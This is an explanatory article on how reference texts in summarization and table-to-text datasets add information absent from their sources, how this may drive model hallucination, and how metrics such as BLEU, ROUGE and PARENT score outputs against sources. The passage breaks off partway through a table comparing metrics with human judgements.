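# Source-reference divergence in training data and unfaithful text generation

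## What does it mean for a reference to say more than its source?

Some text-generating models must work from supplied material, such as an article to summarize, a table to put into words or a passage to answer questions from. Developers usually train these models on pairs of a *source*, the supplied material, and a *reference*, a human-written text that serves as the right answer. Source-reference divergence occurs when the reference contains information that the source lacks, as it often does in the data used to train and test these models. Since the late 2010s, researchers have suspected that models learn from such references to add information of their own, and that this explains a good part of the unsupported detail, or hallucination, in their output.

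The BBC's 2015 news story *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* opens with "Zac Goldsmith will contest the **2016** London mayoral election for the Conservatives". XSum, a widely used summarization dataset, takes the opening sentence of each BBC story as the reference and the rest of the story as the source. Here the source supports nearly everything in the reference. It contains Goldsmith's name, his entry into the race for mayor and his pursuit of the "Tory nomination", from which a reader can infer the party. But it puts the departure of the sitting mayor, Boris Johnson, "next year" without giving the date of writing, so a reader can't infer 2016 without knowing when the story ran. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair as its worked example and marks "2016" as unsupported.

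The journalist wrote the opening as part of the article, so did not need to repeat its information below. The next sentence begins "The Richmond Park and North Kingston MP", which makes sense only to someone who has just read the name. The information became unsupported only when the dataset's compilers separated the opening from the rest of the article and treated it as a summary of what remained.

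### Sources, references and the two uses of a reference

These tasks are forms of *conditional generation*. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) contrasts it with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where no source constrains the text. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a survey, makes a similar distinction by where the information comes from. In summarization, the source normally holds more information than the output needs, and the model's job is to select from it. On that understanding of the task, any added fact is an error, even an interesting one.

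Three conditional tasks matter most here. In summarization, the source is a document. In data-to-text generation, it is a table, a list of attributes and values, or a graph of linked facts, which the model turns into sentences. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the model draws on a short passage, often from Wikipedia, and its input also includes the conversation so far. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, describe the tolerance for additions as very low for summaries and table descriptions and somewhat higher for dialogue, where users also want an engaging partner.

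In all three tasks, developers use references for both training and evaluation. During training, the model learns to reproduce them. Researchers then compare its output on test sources with the references for those sources, usually using BLEU or ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases the texts share. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption behind this comparison, that the reference is the ideal text for a system to produce.

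Their example shows what happens when it isn't. A table about the musician Michael Dahlquist lists his dates, his birthplace (Seattle, Washington) and his occupation (drummer). The reference describes him as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, which the table does not mention. Dhingra and colleagues then score three made-up outputs, identical except for their endings:

| Ending of the output | Does the table support it? | BLEU | ROUGE |
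|---|---|---|---|
| a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | No, and it is false | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| a drummer | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| a drummer from Seattle, Washington | Yes, and it is the most informative | 0.73 | 0.70 |

BLEU ranks the false sentence first because "in the … band" matches the reference word for word. ROUGE ranks the best sentence last. BLEU normally covers a whole test set, so a single sentence only illustrates the mechanism. Still, a developer who chose between models on these scores could end up preferring the one that makes up facts, and the scores would not reveal the problem.

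### What counts as divergence

*Source-reference divergence* means that a reference contains information its source neither states nor implies. Usage varies a little. Dhingra and colleagues, who call such references "divergent", also complain that the Dahlquist reference leaves out useful facts from the table. Mahapatra and Garain measure divergence as one minus the share of distinct words that source and reference have in common. That number rises when a reference adds facts, but also when it omits them or uses a different word, such as "Conservatives" where the source has "Tory". Only the additions matter to whether models learn to invent facts.

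The word "implies" in the definition is hard to apply. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who knows the connection writes "President Obama". Under the paper's strict reading, the source does not support this phrase, though many readers would accept it. Trained annotators also disagree about such cases. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three annotators judged whether summaries were faithful, and their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counts of divergence therefore depend partly on how strictly the people counting read the source.

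A text is *faithful* if its source fully supports it, and *factual* if it is true in the world. A text can be one without the other. "2016" in the BBC reference is factual but unfaithful. If the article had misprinted the number of votes, a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but not factual. Ji and colleagues warn that some researchers treat the source as the standard of fact, which makes the two terms equivalent. They keep the terms separate, as Maynez and colleagues do. The distinction is essential here because a writer who adds true background knowledge to a reference still gives the model an example of going beyond the source.

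Hallucinations come in two kinds, and models' summaries of the Goldsmith article contain both. One model in the study by Maynez and colleagues wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but it does not describe him as a former mayor. This is an *intrinsic* hallucination, which misrepresents material from the source. Another model called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". No Nigel appears in the source, so this is an *extrinsic* hallucination, content that a reader could not infer from the source. Extrinsic content can be true. A third model, pretrained on a large body of general text, correctly added "2016", as the journalist had, but it also named a Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.

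The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is not firm, because definitions differ. Ji and colleagues define intrinsic hallucination more narrowly, as output that contradicts the source. Nothing in the article contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor, so the phrase about him seems to be extrinsic under their definition.

Newer work has changed the meanings of the terms further. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the shift to the spread of large language models, which mostly answer open-ended requests with no source attached. In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for such models, "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data, and "intrinsic" includes content that the input does not support. An invented detail in a summary could therefore be extrinsic in the older papers and intrinsic in the newer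 ones. The older sense, which compares text with the supplied source, is better suited to studying divergence.

### How the training works

Developers train these models by *maximum likelihood*. They give the model a source and the reference's words up to some point, then adjust the model so that the reference's next word becomes more probable. They repeat this for every word of every reference.

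Training increases the sum, over all the words of all the references, of log P(next word | source, words so far). With the Goldsmith pair, the model receives the article body and the words "Zac Goldsmith will contest the", and training makes "2016" more likely as the next word. No term in the sum depends on whether the source supports the next word. Maynez and colleagues note that the objective does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.

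### Where the extra information comes from

Ji and colleagues trace divergence to two origins. One is *heuristic data collection*. Training a neural model takes many thousands of pairs, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive, so dataset builders find existing texts and pair them by a rule of thumb. Even when two such texts are about the same thing, they rarely hold the same information, because they were written for different purposes. XSum and WikiBio were both built this way. WikiBio, the source of the Dahlquist example, pairs the fact box on a Wikipedia biography with the first sentence of the same page. Wikipedia's editors wrote that sentence to introduce a person, and had no reason to confine themselves to what the box contained.

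The other origin is *innate divergence*, where the task itself invites additions. Chat is the standard case, because a good reply may offer an opinion or a relevant fact from outside the supplied passage. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, reproduce an exchange from a dialogue dataset in which one speaker had a snippet about science fiction exploring the consequences of scientific innovation. The speaker recommended the television series *Fringe* and praised its writing. This is good conversation, but the snippet supports none of it. Dziri and colleagues count a reply as hallucinated whenever it cannot be verified from the snippet, even if it is true. Dialogue is a mixed case, though, because they also suspect the collection process, in which the crowdworkers who wrote the dialogues had little incentive to stick to their snippets.

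Dataset builders can avoid divergence that comes from how sources and references were paired by commissioning references for their sources, but they can remove divergence that comes with the task only by asking for a different kind of text. The surveys do not quite agree on which tasks have which kind of divergence. Ji and colleagues illustrate heuristic collection with a table-to-text dataset, while Li and colleagues, who adopt the same two origins, list table-to-text generation among the tasks where divergence may be inevitable.

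WikiTableText, a dataset of Wikipedia table rows with one-sentence descriptions, gives some support to Li and colleagues on this point. Bao, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Table-to-Text*, had annotators write the descriptions instead of pairing existing texts. They showed annotators a row with its column headers and caption, asked for a sentence covering at least two cells, and told them not to look anything up on the web, to keep out outside knowledge. Even so, Mahapatra and Garain reproduce a reference from the dataset with the phrases "scrolling performer" and "fun game", neither of which has any basis in the table. Their companion paper, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), shows the same thing in E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, where a reference adds that a place "is reasonably priced".

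They blame, among other things, each annotator's background knowledge. That seems right but incomplete. Bao and colleagues could forbid annotators to search for information, but couldn't stop them from using what they remembered. Background knowledge doesn't explain "fun game", however, which is just the sort of thing people write when they describe a game. Isolated examples can't show how often this happens, but they do show that commissioned references can diverge too. Such cases don't fit neatly into a division between divergence from automatic pairing and divergence from tasks that call for additions.

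### The causal claim

In their 2022 surveys, Ji and colleagues call divergence the main cause of hallucination on the data side, and Li and colleagues call it one of the main reasons for extrinsic hallucination in particular. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent review, makes the same point about summarization. It says that a model trained on references that go beyond their documents learns that summarizing involves some invention.

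Li and colleagues support the claim by comparing two news datasets. Human annotators found 60.7% of the summaries by PEGASUS, a summarization model, unfaithful on XSum, compared with 13.3% on CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories whose references add less information beyond the source. For BART, another model, the figures were 66.7% and 24.7%. The comparison fits the claim but does not isolate the cause, because the datasets also differ in how well copying works. XSum calls for a single sentence that a model cannot produce well by copying from the article. Copying works much better on CNN/DM, and a model that copies has fewer chances to introduce unsupported content.

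Ji and colleagues cite evidence that models hallucinate even when their training data contains very little divergence. They point to other possible causes, including errors in how a model interprets its input, randomness in how it picks words, and a tendency to rely on what it learned in earlier training over the input text. The references could still play a large role. If they do, a model trained on cleaner pairs should invent less than the same model trained on the original pairs, which researchers can test.

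## How often do news summaries used for training go beyond their articles?

News summaries used for training often go beyond their articles, though how often varies a lot between datasets. Researchers who read samples by hand found unsupported content in about a fifth of the reference summaries in CNN/DM and in between half and three quarters of those in XSum. The share in Gigaword, an older dataset of headlines, was between those two. Much of the difference comes from how the compilers turned news pages into pairs of articles and summaries.

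### Turning news pages into pairs

To train a model that writes headlines, Rush, Chopra and Weston (2015), in *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization*, used Gigaword, a collection of news articles from several publishers. They paired each headline with only the first sentence of its article, which gave them about 4 million pairs. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) describes the task as closer to paraphrasing a sentence than to summarizing. Pairing headlines with first sentences also makes some divergence almost inevitable, because the headline writer could draw on the whole article. For example, a name that first appears in the fourth paragraph can be in the reference but not in the source.

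Other additions have nothing to do with the story. *How well do you know your summarization datasets?* (Tejaswin, Naik and Liu, 2021) reproduces a sentence about the United States claiming credit for a ceasefire between Israel and "Lebanese guerrillas", paired with the headline "US takes the credit for Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire by Carole Landry". A reader who follows the news could infer that the guerrillas are Hezbollah, but nobody could infer the reporter's name. In another pair, a report of a rugby match has the headline "London testing, please ignore".

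CNN/DM began as a reading-comprehension dataset. CNN and the Daily Mail both publish a few bullet points with each story, and Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected these along with some 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. They made questions by blanking out one name in a bullet point for a model to find in the article, and discarded any question whose answer did not appear there. Other researchers later adapted the collection for summarization, using the bullet points as reference summaries. These summaries still contain names that their articles lack, so the check on answers does not seem to have kept such names out.

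In *SUMMVIS*, a paper on a tool for comparing summaries with their articles, Vig, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) show one such case. The reference names a Timothy Winslow, whom the article never mentions. Vig and colleagues suspect that the name came from the page's metadata, such as the author field, which the writer of the bullet points could see but the dataset left out. A model trained on CNN/DM summarized the same article mostly by copying sentences from it, but also inserted the name "David Wheeler", which is in neither the article nor the reference. Vig and colleagues suggest that the training references may explain this insertion, but one example can't establish that they do.

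In CNN/DM, the article stays whole and the bullet points summarize that same text. XSum lacks this safeguard because it removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the summary. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the dataset so that a model could not succeed by copying sentences. BBC pages of the time gave the opening sentence its own HTML class, so the researchers used a script to extract it from 226,711 archived articles from 2010 to 2017. These sentences were professionally written, usually by the article's author, and free to collect.

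XSum is harder to summarize by copying than the CNN and Daily Mail datasets, as Narayan and colleagues intended. A summarizer that copies the first sentence left after the reference is removed gets a ROUGE score of 16 on XSum, while one that copies the first three or four sentences gets 29 on the CNN articles and 41 on the Daily Mail articles. About 36% of the words in XSum references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. Narayan and colleagues took this as a sign that the references are more *abstractive*, meaning that they reword the article instead of quoting it. But added information also brings in new words, so XSum looked like a demanding test of rewording partly because its references diverge from their articles.

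Removing an article's opening to use as the reference summary does not always leave the reference unsupported. In Narayan and colleagues' example, the reference reports that a light aircraft killed a man and a child in an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach. The remaining text starts with "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", where "the incident" refers to the event described in the removed sentence. Later paragraphs repeat the landing and the deaths, and a mention of Lisbon allows readers to infer the country. Whether a reference is supported depends on how much of the opening the journalist repeated later. First names, dates and places are the most likely to lose support, because news stories tend to give them in full at the start and then use shorter forms such as "Mr Goldsmith" or "next year".

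### The 2020 study of XSum

Maynez and colleagues made the most detailed check of these references. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and took five summaries of each: the BBC reference and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 summaries. They had practised in two pilot rounds and were told to ignore the quality of the writing. They highlighted any words that the article did not support and labelled them intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) or extrinsic (not inferable from it). A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

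| Author of the summary | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic, but judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (the references) | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% | not checked |
| PtGen, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S, a convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% | 3.4% |
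| BertS2S, a Transformer pretrained on general text | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% | 6.6% |

Each figure is a share of the 500 summaries by that author. A summary can contain both kinds of hallucination, so the two columns add up to more than the total.

More than three quarters of the references contained something that three annotators independently failed to find in the article. Across the 500 references, the annotators marked a total of 1,807 extrinsic passages, with an average length of about seven words. Each annotator therefore marked an average of eight or nine words per reference, and XSum references average only 23 words. In a typical pair, over a third of the text that the model has to reproduce may lack support in the article.

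The systems' overall rates are close to the journalists', and two of the four, PtGen and BertS2S, added outside information significantly less often than the journalists did. But every system made intrinsic errors at more than twice the journalists' rate. A model in the study by Tejaswin and colleagues made this kind of error when it called Hyundai a "US carmaker", although the article describes it as a South Korean firm. The references contained few such misreadings to imitate, so divergence is a poor explanation for most of the systems' intrinsic errors. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to weak understanding of the document as a whole.

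Extrinsic additions fit the divergence account better, but the systems' additions differed from the journalists' in accuracy. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google to check whether the systems' hallucinated summaries were true. Only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic content passed. BertS2S did best, at roughly 10%, probably because pretraining had given it some knowledge of the world. The summaries that failed may still have been partly true, because a summary passed only if all three annotators accepted everything in it. One with a correct year and an invented name would fail. The annotators agreed closely in this round, which suggests that few summaries failed because of a single dissenter.

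Nobody checked whether the journalists' additions were true. Maynez and colleagues left the references out of the second round because they were "presumably factual". This is a reasonable assumption about BBC news, and the Goldsmith reference supports it. But the comparison between journalists who add true facts and systems that add false ones rests on measurements of the systems alone.

If the assumption holds, the systems wrote like people who know more than the article says, without knowing more. This is what one would expect of a model trained on such references. It isn't proof, because all four systems trained on the same references and the study had no comparison group trained on cleaner ones. (Whether a true addition is a fault at all is a separate question.)

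The systems' scores are also out of date, since PtGen is from 2017 and the newest of the four is from around 2020. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters summarize XSum articles from an instruction alone, without training on the references. An automatic checker found support for 81.5% of the model's sentences. That figure counts sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the 26.9% of BertS2S summaries that were free of hallucination, but the situation has clearly changed. The figures for the references have not dated in the same way, because the BBC sentences in the dataset are still the same.

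### Audits of the other datasets

Two earlier papers often cited on this question report that around 30% of summaries were unfaithful, but both measured model outputs rather than reference summaries. *Faithful to the Original* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2017) classed 27 of 100 outputs from a standard model on Gigaword as fake. In its main example, the source says that the repatriation of Bosnian Muslims was postponed, but the model's summary says that the Muslims were postponed. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) found factual inconsistencies in 60 of 200 summaries by models of the CNN/DM generation.

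Kryściński and colleagues also examined references, but only for defects that a simple text search can find, such as links to other stories, leftover HTML and placeholder text. One CNN/DM reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends by inviting the reader to an article about a Christmas party. They found such defects in 0.47% of CNN/DM's training pairs and 4.19% of its test pairs. In Newsroom, a dataset drawn from 38 news outlets, the rate was about 3.2% throughout. These rates are best treated as minimums, because a pattern search can catch "READ:" followed by a headline but not a fluent sentence that names someone who isn't in the article.

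Tejaswin and colleagues looked for reference summaries that go beyond their source articles. They took 200 article-summary pairs from each of three datasets and assigned every pair to one of six classes. Three classes are for defective pairs: the reference is cut off or unrelated to the source, it contains a name, date or event that the source lacks, or it rests on some other idea that the source lacks. The other three are for supported references and record how much rewording or reasoning they required. Two of the researchers labelled each pair separately and agreed on about 70%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

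The defective classes contained 55% of the XSum pairs, 44.5% of the Gigaword pairs and 18% of the CNN/DM pairs. In XSum, nearly all the defects were unsupported content, since only two of the 200 references were cut off or unrelated. In Gigaword, cut-off or unrelated references made up almost 14% of the sample, leaving about 30% with unsupported names or ideas.

The Gigaword figure comes from test pairs, and the training pairs are probably different. Tejaswin and colleagues warn that a model would be learning from very noisy data if the two were similar. But according to *Structure-Infused Copy Mechanisms for Abstractive Summarization* (2018), the usual preparation of Gigaword removes training pairs whose headline and sentence share few words, and leaves the test set unchanged. This should remove most headlines like "London testing, please ignore". It would do little about additions like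 "by Carole Landry", because the rest of that headline overlaps heavily with its sentence. The test sample may therefore be a fair guide to unsupported details in the training data, but it probably overstates the share of unrelated pairs.

The gap between XSum and CNN/DM is more reliable, because the same people read both samples by the same rules. It is also wider than it looks, because CNN/DM references contain unsupported details much less often even though they are far longer, at about 54 words compared with 21 for XSum. The most likely reason for the gap is that XSum's articles have had their opening sentence removed.

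More recently, Harary and colleagues called CNN/DM references generally faithful and cited the 2020 study for the inconsistencies in XSum. Their own experiment offers some indirect support for this difference. They steered Llama 3 models away from words that the article did not support, then measured the change in ROUGE, which scores a summary's overlap with the reference. On CNN/DM, the smallest model's score rose by 0.9 points, and the larger models' scores hardly changed. On XSum, all three models' scores fell slightly, which would make sense if the references themselves include details that are not in the articles.

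### Why two audits of XSum disagree

The two audits of XSum applied different rules, and their hand counts, 55% and 76.9%, are too far apart for sampling error alone to explain. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way for the lower figure, which comes from 200 pairs, and about four for the higher, which comes from 500.

Tejaswin and colleagues gave each article-summary pair a single label and looked for entities and ideas missing from the article. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check the summary word by word, so a single unsupported adjective could be enough to count against it. For example, an XSum reference about Hyundai says that the company will defer payments for US federal employees "affected by the partial government shutdown". The article describes the shutdown at length but never calls it partial. Tejaswin and colleagues classed this pair as a paraphrase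 with full support, as most readers would. Annotators marking individual words could easily have highlighted "partial", and the reference would then have been counted in the 76.9% with unsupported content.

Maynez and colleagues also ran an entailment classifier, a model that predicts whether one text follows from another. It classified only 32.8% of the reference summaries as following from their articles, a lower share than for the summaries from three of the four systems. The classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, not on whole articles, so its exact percentages are weak evidence.

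Requiring all three annotators to agree, on the other hand, lowers the count. Under this rule, about 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries in the 2020 study contained a hallucination, but the study went on to check whether 1,869 were true. Maynez and colleagues don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the second round included summaries that only one or two annotators had marked. If so, counting any annotator's mark would have raised the systems' rate from 77% to about 93%, and presumably raised the rate for the references too.

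## How far do the texts in table-to-text datasets diverge from their tables, and how can outputs be scored against them?

Many table-to-text datasets pair tables with texts written for other purposes, and these texts often contain much that the tables don't. In WikiBio, which consists of Wikipedia biographies, judges found only 38% of references fully supported by the table. In RotoWire, which consists of basketball reports, about 40% of the content has no direct match in the accompanying statistics. Texts diverge much less from their tables in datasets whose builders commissioned or revised them. Divergence also distorts the scores used to compare models. One widely used remedy is PARENT, a metric that checks an output against the table as well as the reference.

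### Existing texts paired with tables

Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, built WikiBio from 728,321 biographies in the English Wikipedia. The first sentence of a biography averages 26.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks), of which only 9.5 also occur in the table. Some of the other tokens are words like "was", which every sentence needs but a table rarely contains, but many could state facts that are missing from the table.

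Lebret and colleagues' main example is Frederick Parker-Rhodes, whose article introduces him as an English linguist, plant pathologist, computer scientist, mathematician, mystic and mycologist. The table does not state his occupation directly, and it gives a different birth month than the article does. One version of their model copied his name and dates from the table but called him an Australian rules footballer. They attribute this to the model falling back on the most common occupation in Wikipedia for someone who has died. A version that took in all the words of the table called him a computer scientist. They also point out that their training penalized a wrong occupation no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

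Dhingra and colleagues measured WikiBio's divergence by asking three crowdworkers to judge whether each reference mentioned only information that a reader could infer from its table. By majority vote, 38% of the references met this standard. That figure is rough, since the workers' agreement was only 0.30, where 1 is perfect, partly because they disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer.

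*Creating Training Corpora for NLG Micro-Planning* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) examined 50 random WikiBio pairs and found none in which the text and data matched. To match, a text had to express everything in the data and nothing else. A WikiBio table has about 20 fields, usually too many for one sentence, so most pairs would fail that test even if the references added nothing to the tables.

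RotoWire has longer texts, averaging 337 words. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) paired professional reports on about 4,900 NBA games with 628 records per game, such as the points scored by one player. The reports were for fantasy basketball fans, who care mainly about players' statistics, so Wiseman and colleagues had reason to hope that the writers would keep to the numbers.

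The writers often did not. The sample report on a win by the Atlanta Hawks over the Miami Heat mentions that Miami held just one lead, in the first five minutes, which no table of totals can show. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, estimated that about 40% of the reports' content does not correspond to any record, and sorted the unsupported sentences in 30 reports by type:

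| What the sentence is about | Share of unsupported sentences |
|---|---|
| History, such as recent games, averages and career highs | 43.9% |
| The team's schedule, such as its next opponent | 21.0% |
| Events during the game, such as a winning shot with a second left | 14.7% |
| Judgements, such as that a player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Statistics added up over several players | 5.7% |

The last type is arguably not divergence, because a reader can do the addition. The others require knowledge or opinions that the writer had and the model lacks. Wang quotes a system trained for this task. Describing a win by the Houston Rockets, it wrote that they were down by eight at halftime, then outscored the Denver Nuggets 59–42 "to seal the victory on the road". This reads like a typical sports report, but the table lists Houston as the home team.

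Chart summaries have a similar problem. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) found that 20 of 50 reference summaries from a dataset of charts on the website Statista contained information with no basis in the chart.

### Commissioned, trimmed and revised texts

Gardent and colleagues built WebNLG by asking crowdworkers to put data into words. The data consists of triples, such as (John E Blaha, birthPlace, San Antonio), from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Workers wrote a sentence for each triple. For larger sets of up to seven triples, they merged these sentences into one text, which lowered the risk of misreading the data. Five checkers then answered three questions about each merged text, including whether it contained "all and only the information from the data". Gardent and colleagues dropped any text that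 three checkers faulted on the same question, which removed 8.7% of the corpus. The full version has 25,298 texts, according to *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019), far fewer than WikiBio.

Commissioned texts sometimes contain errors, and researchers later released a corrected version of the E2E restaurant dataset (*XQDT*, 2026). Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *ToTTo* that texts written from scratch also often lack variety in structure and style. Two other datasets therefore start from existing texts and remove what the tables do not support.

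For RotoWire-FG ("fact grounding"), Wang did this with a rule-based program that matched numbers in the reports to records in the tables. It kept a run of sentences about a player or team only if at least one number in it matched. Wang also added team statistics that the original tables lacked and about 2,600 newer games. The average report shrank from 334 words to 206. Since the rule keeps or drops whole sentences, an unsupported remark can remain next to a supported number.

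ToTTo relies on human editors instead. Parikh and colleagues used simple rules to find Wikipedia sentences that probably described a table, such as sentences that shared a number or several cells with it. In one such sentence, the sprinter Gabriele Becker, identified only as "she", was selected for two events at the 1995 World Championships because she had won the German under-23 title over 100 metres. An annotator highlighted the cells that supported the sentence and deleted the unsupported parts, including the German title. The annotator then replaced "she" with Becker's name, and a second annotator corrected the grammar. The result was "Gabriele Becker competed at the 1995 World Championships both individually and in the relay." A model trained on ToTTo receives the table with its highlighted cells and must produce the edited sentence.

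The editing also shows how poorly the rules had matched sentences to tables. Annotators found no support for about 30% of the sentences, which never entered the dataset. Deletion changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.

Human judges rated 93.6% of ToTTo's revised references faithful. The test was slightly lenient, because the judges accepted information from either the table or another annotator's version of the sentence. Under the same rule, they rated only 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs of two models trained on ToTTo faithful. Parikh and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models struggle with faithfulness even when their references are clean. The models are from 2020, but the result still counts against any claim that divergence explains all unfaithful output.

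### When judges preferred a model to the references

In the WikiBio study, people did not even rank the references first. Dhingra and colleagues took 1,100 tables and showed crowdworkers two descriptions of the same table at a time, some by models and some from Wikipedia. About 500 workers made 8,800 such comparisons, one worker to each. A statistical method then turned the preferences into a score for each model and for the references:

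| Author of the descriptions | Score |
|---|---|
| Pointer-generator, which can copy words from the table | 0.40 |
| Wikipedia editors (the references) | 0.20 |
| Neural model with attention but no copying | −0.12 |
| Fixed template | −0.19 |
| Basic neural model | −0.28 |

The margins of error are about 0.03 or 0.04, so the pointer-generator's lead over the references is not due to sampling error. It partly reflects the instructions, which required workers to consider how natural, faithful and informative each sentence was, and to mark a sentence down for any information that was not in the table, even if it was true and valuable. Someone who wanted to read about the person might have preferred the references.

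The pointer-generator scored higher than the references, although it was trained on references of the same kind. For example, the reference for the American DJ Chris Fortier includes a claim that the table does not support, that he co-founded and owns Fade Records. The model's output omits this claim, though it mentions Melbourne, Florida, twice. The other neural models were trained on the same data and scored far lower, so a model's design matters as well as its references. However, the scores combine three qualities and do not separately measure how much unsupported content each model produced.

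### Why BLEU and ROUGE mislead

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with the reference alone, which is why BLEU gave a higher score to a sentence that wrongly placed Michael Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead. The same problem appeared across a whole test set when Wang retrained three existing models on trimmed RotoWire reports and scored them against the untrimmed originals. For a model that first plans which records to mention, the share of facts extracted from its output that matched the table rose from 87.5% to 91.5%, while its BLEU score fell from 16.5 to 10.3. Its words and phrases matched the references more often than before, but BLEU penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference, and the references were long partly because of the unsupported sentences that Wang had removed from training.

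Wiseman and colleagues had already found BLEU unsatisfactory for long texts and designed an alternative. They trained a program to extract facts from a report, such as (Miami Heat, 95, points), and looked each one up in the table. The share that matches, which they call relation generation precision, measures accuracy without using the reference. Their program classified facts with over 90% accuracy but recovered only about 60% of those the records supported.

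This method misses errors where divergence is worst. Wang points out that the program extracts only the kinds of fact that the table has a place for. If a model invents a winning streak or a halftime deficit, the program extracts no record to check, so the method does not penalize the invention, which may even raise BLEU. The method also requires a new extraction program for each kind of table.

### How PARENT works

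Dhingra and colleagues designed PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) to score outputs against both the table and the reference while discounting the parts of the reference that the table doesn't support. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive tokens, and PARENT uses runs of one to four.

The metric first estimates the **entailment probability** w(g) of each n-gram g, which is the probability that g is correct given the table. The simpler version, PARENT-W, uses the share of g's words that occur anywhere in the table, including its field names. In the Dahlquist example, w("Seattle") is 1, w("Silkworm") is 0 and w("Seattle band") is 0.5. The other version, PARENT-C, learns from training pairs which words tend to appear with which table entries, so it can assign a nonzero probability to words that are not in the table.

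**Precision.** Precision measures how much of the output is correct. Each n-gram in the output earns

credit(g) = p(g) + (1 − p(g)) × w(g)

where p(g) is the share of its occurrences that the reference matches. An n-gram fully matched in the reference earns 1, and one that is absent from the reference earns w(g). Precision for each n is the average credit, and the metric combines the four values by a geometric mean, which is low if any one of them is low.

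**Recall against the reference.** This part measures how much of the reference the output covers, but it weights every n-gram in the reference by w(g):

recall = (total w(g) of the reference n-grams that the output contains) ÷ (total w(g) of all the reference n-grams)

An output that omits "Silkworm" loses nothing for that word, because its weight is zero. The four lengths again combine by a geometric mean.

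To measure recall against the table, the metric computes the share of each entry's words that appear in the output in the same order, then averages these shares over all entries. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues changed this step to count only the highlighted cells.

**Combination.** A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two kinds of recall:

total recall = (recall against the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against the table)^λ

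Researchers can tune λ on human judgements. Without any, they can set 1 − λ to the reference's own recall against the table, so that a reference that covers little of the table has less influence. On WikiBio this gives an average λ of 0.6. The PARENT score for one output is then

2 × precision × total recall ÷ (precision + total recall)

and a model's score is the average over all its outputs.

The three Dahlquist candidates differ only in their endings. In the false one, "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead", the words "California", "Grateful" and "Dead" get no credit for precision. The ending "a drummer" has no such words, but it omits Seattle, which is in both the table and the reference. In "a drummer from Seattle, Washington", the word "Washington" gets full credit because it is in the table, although it isn't in the reference, and including the birthplace raises both kinds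 of recall. PARENT ranks the three correctly, with scores of 0.76, 0.82 and 0.84.

The false sentence still scores only 0.06 below the plain one, because most of it is correct and "in the … band" earns full credit for matching the reference, even though the table supports none of that phrase. Dhingra and colleagues accept such matches because a system is very unlikely to produce the reference's extra information, such as "Silkworm", by chance. That assumption was reasonable for models trained only on table-text pairs, but it is weaker for a language model that was trained on Wikipedia and may have memorized the band's name. PARENT would then treat the unsupported name as correct.

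### How well PARENT agrees with people

Dhingra and colleagues tested the metrics by calculating the correlation between each metric's scores for the models and the human scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the metric tends to give higher scores to the models that people rated lower. They ran one test on four different kinds of model and another on 13 settings of the pointer-generator.

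| Metric | Four kinds of model | 13 settings of one model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
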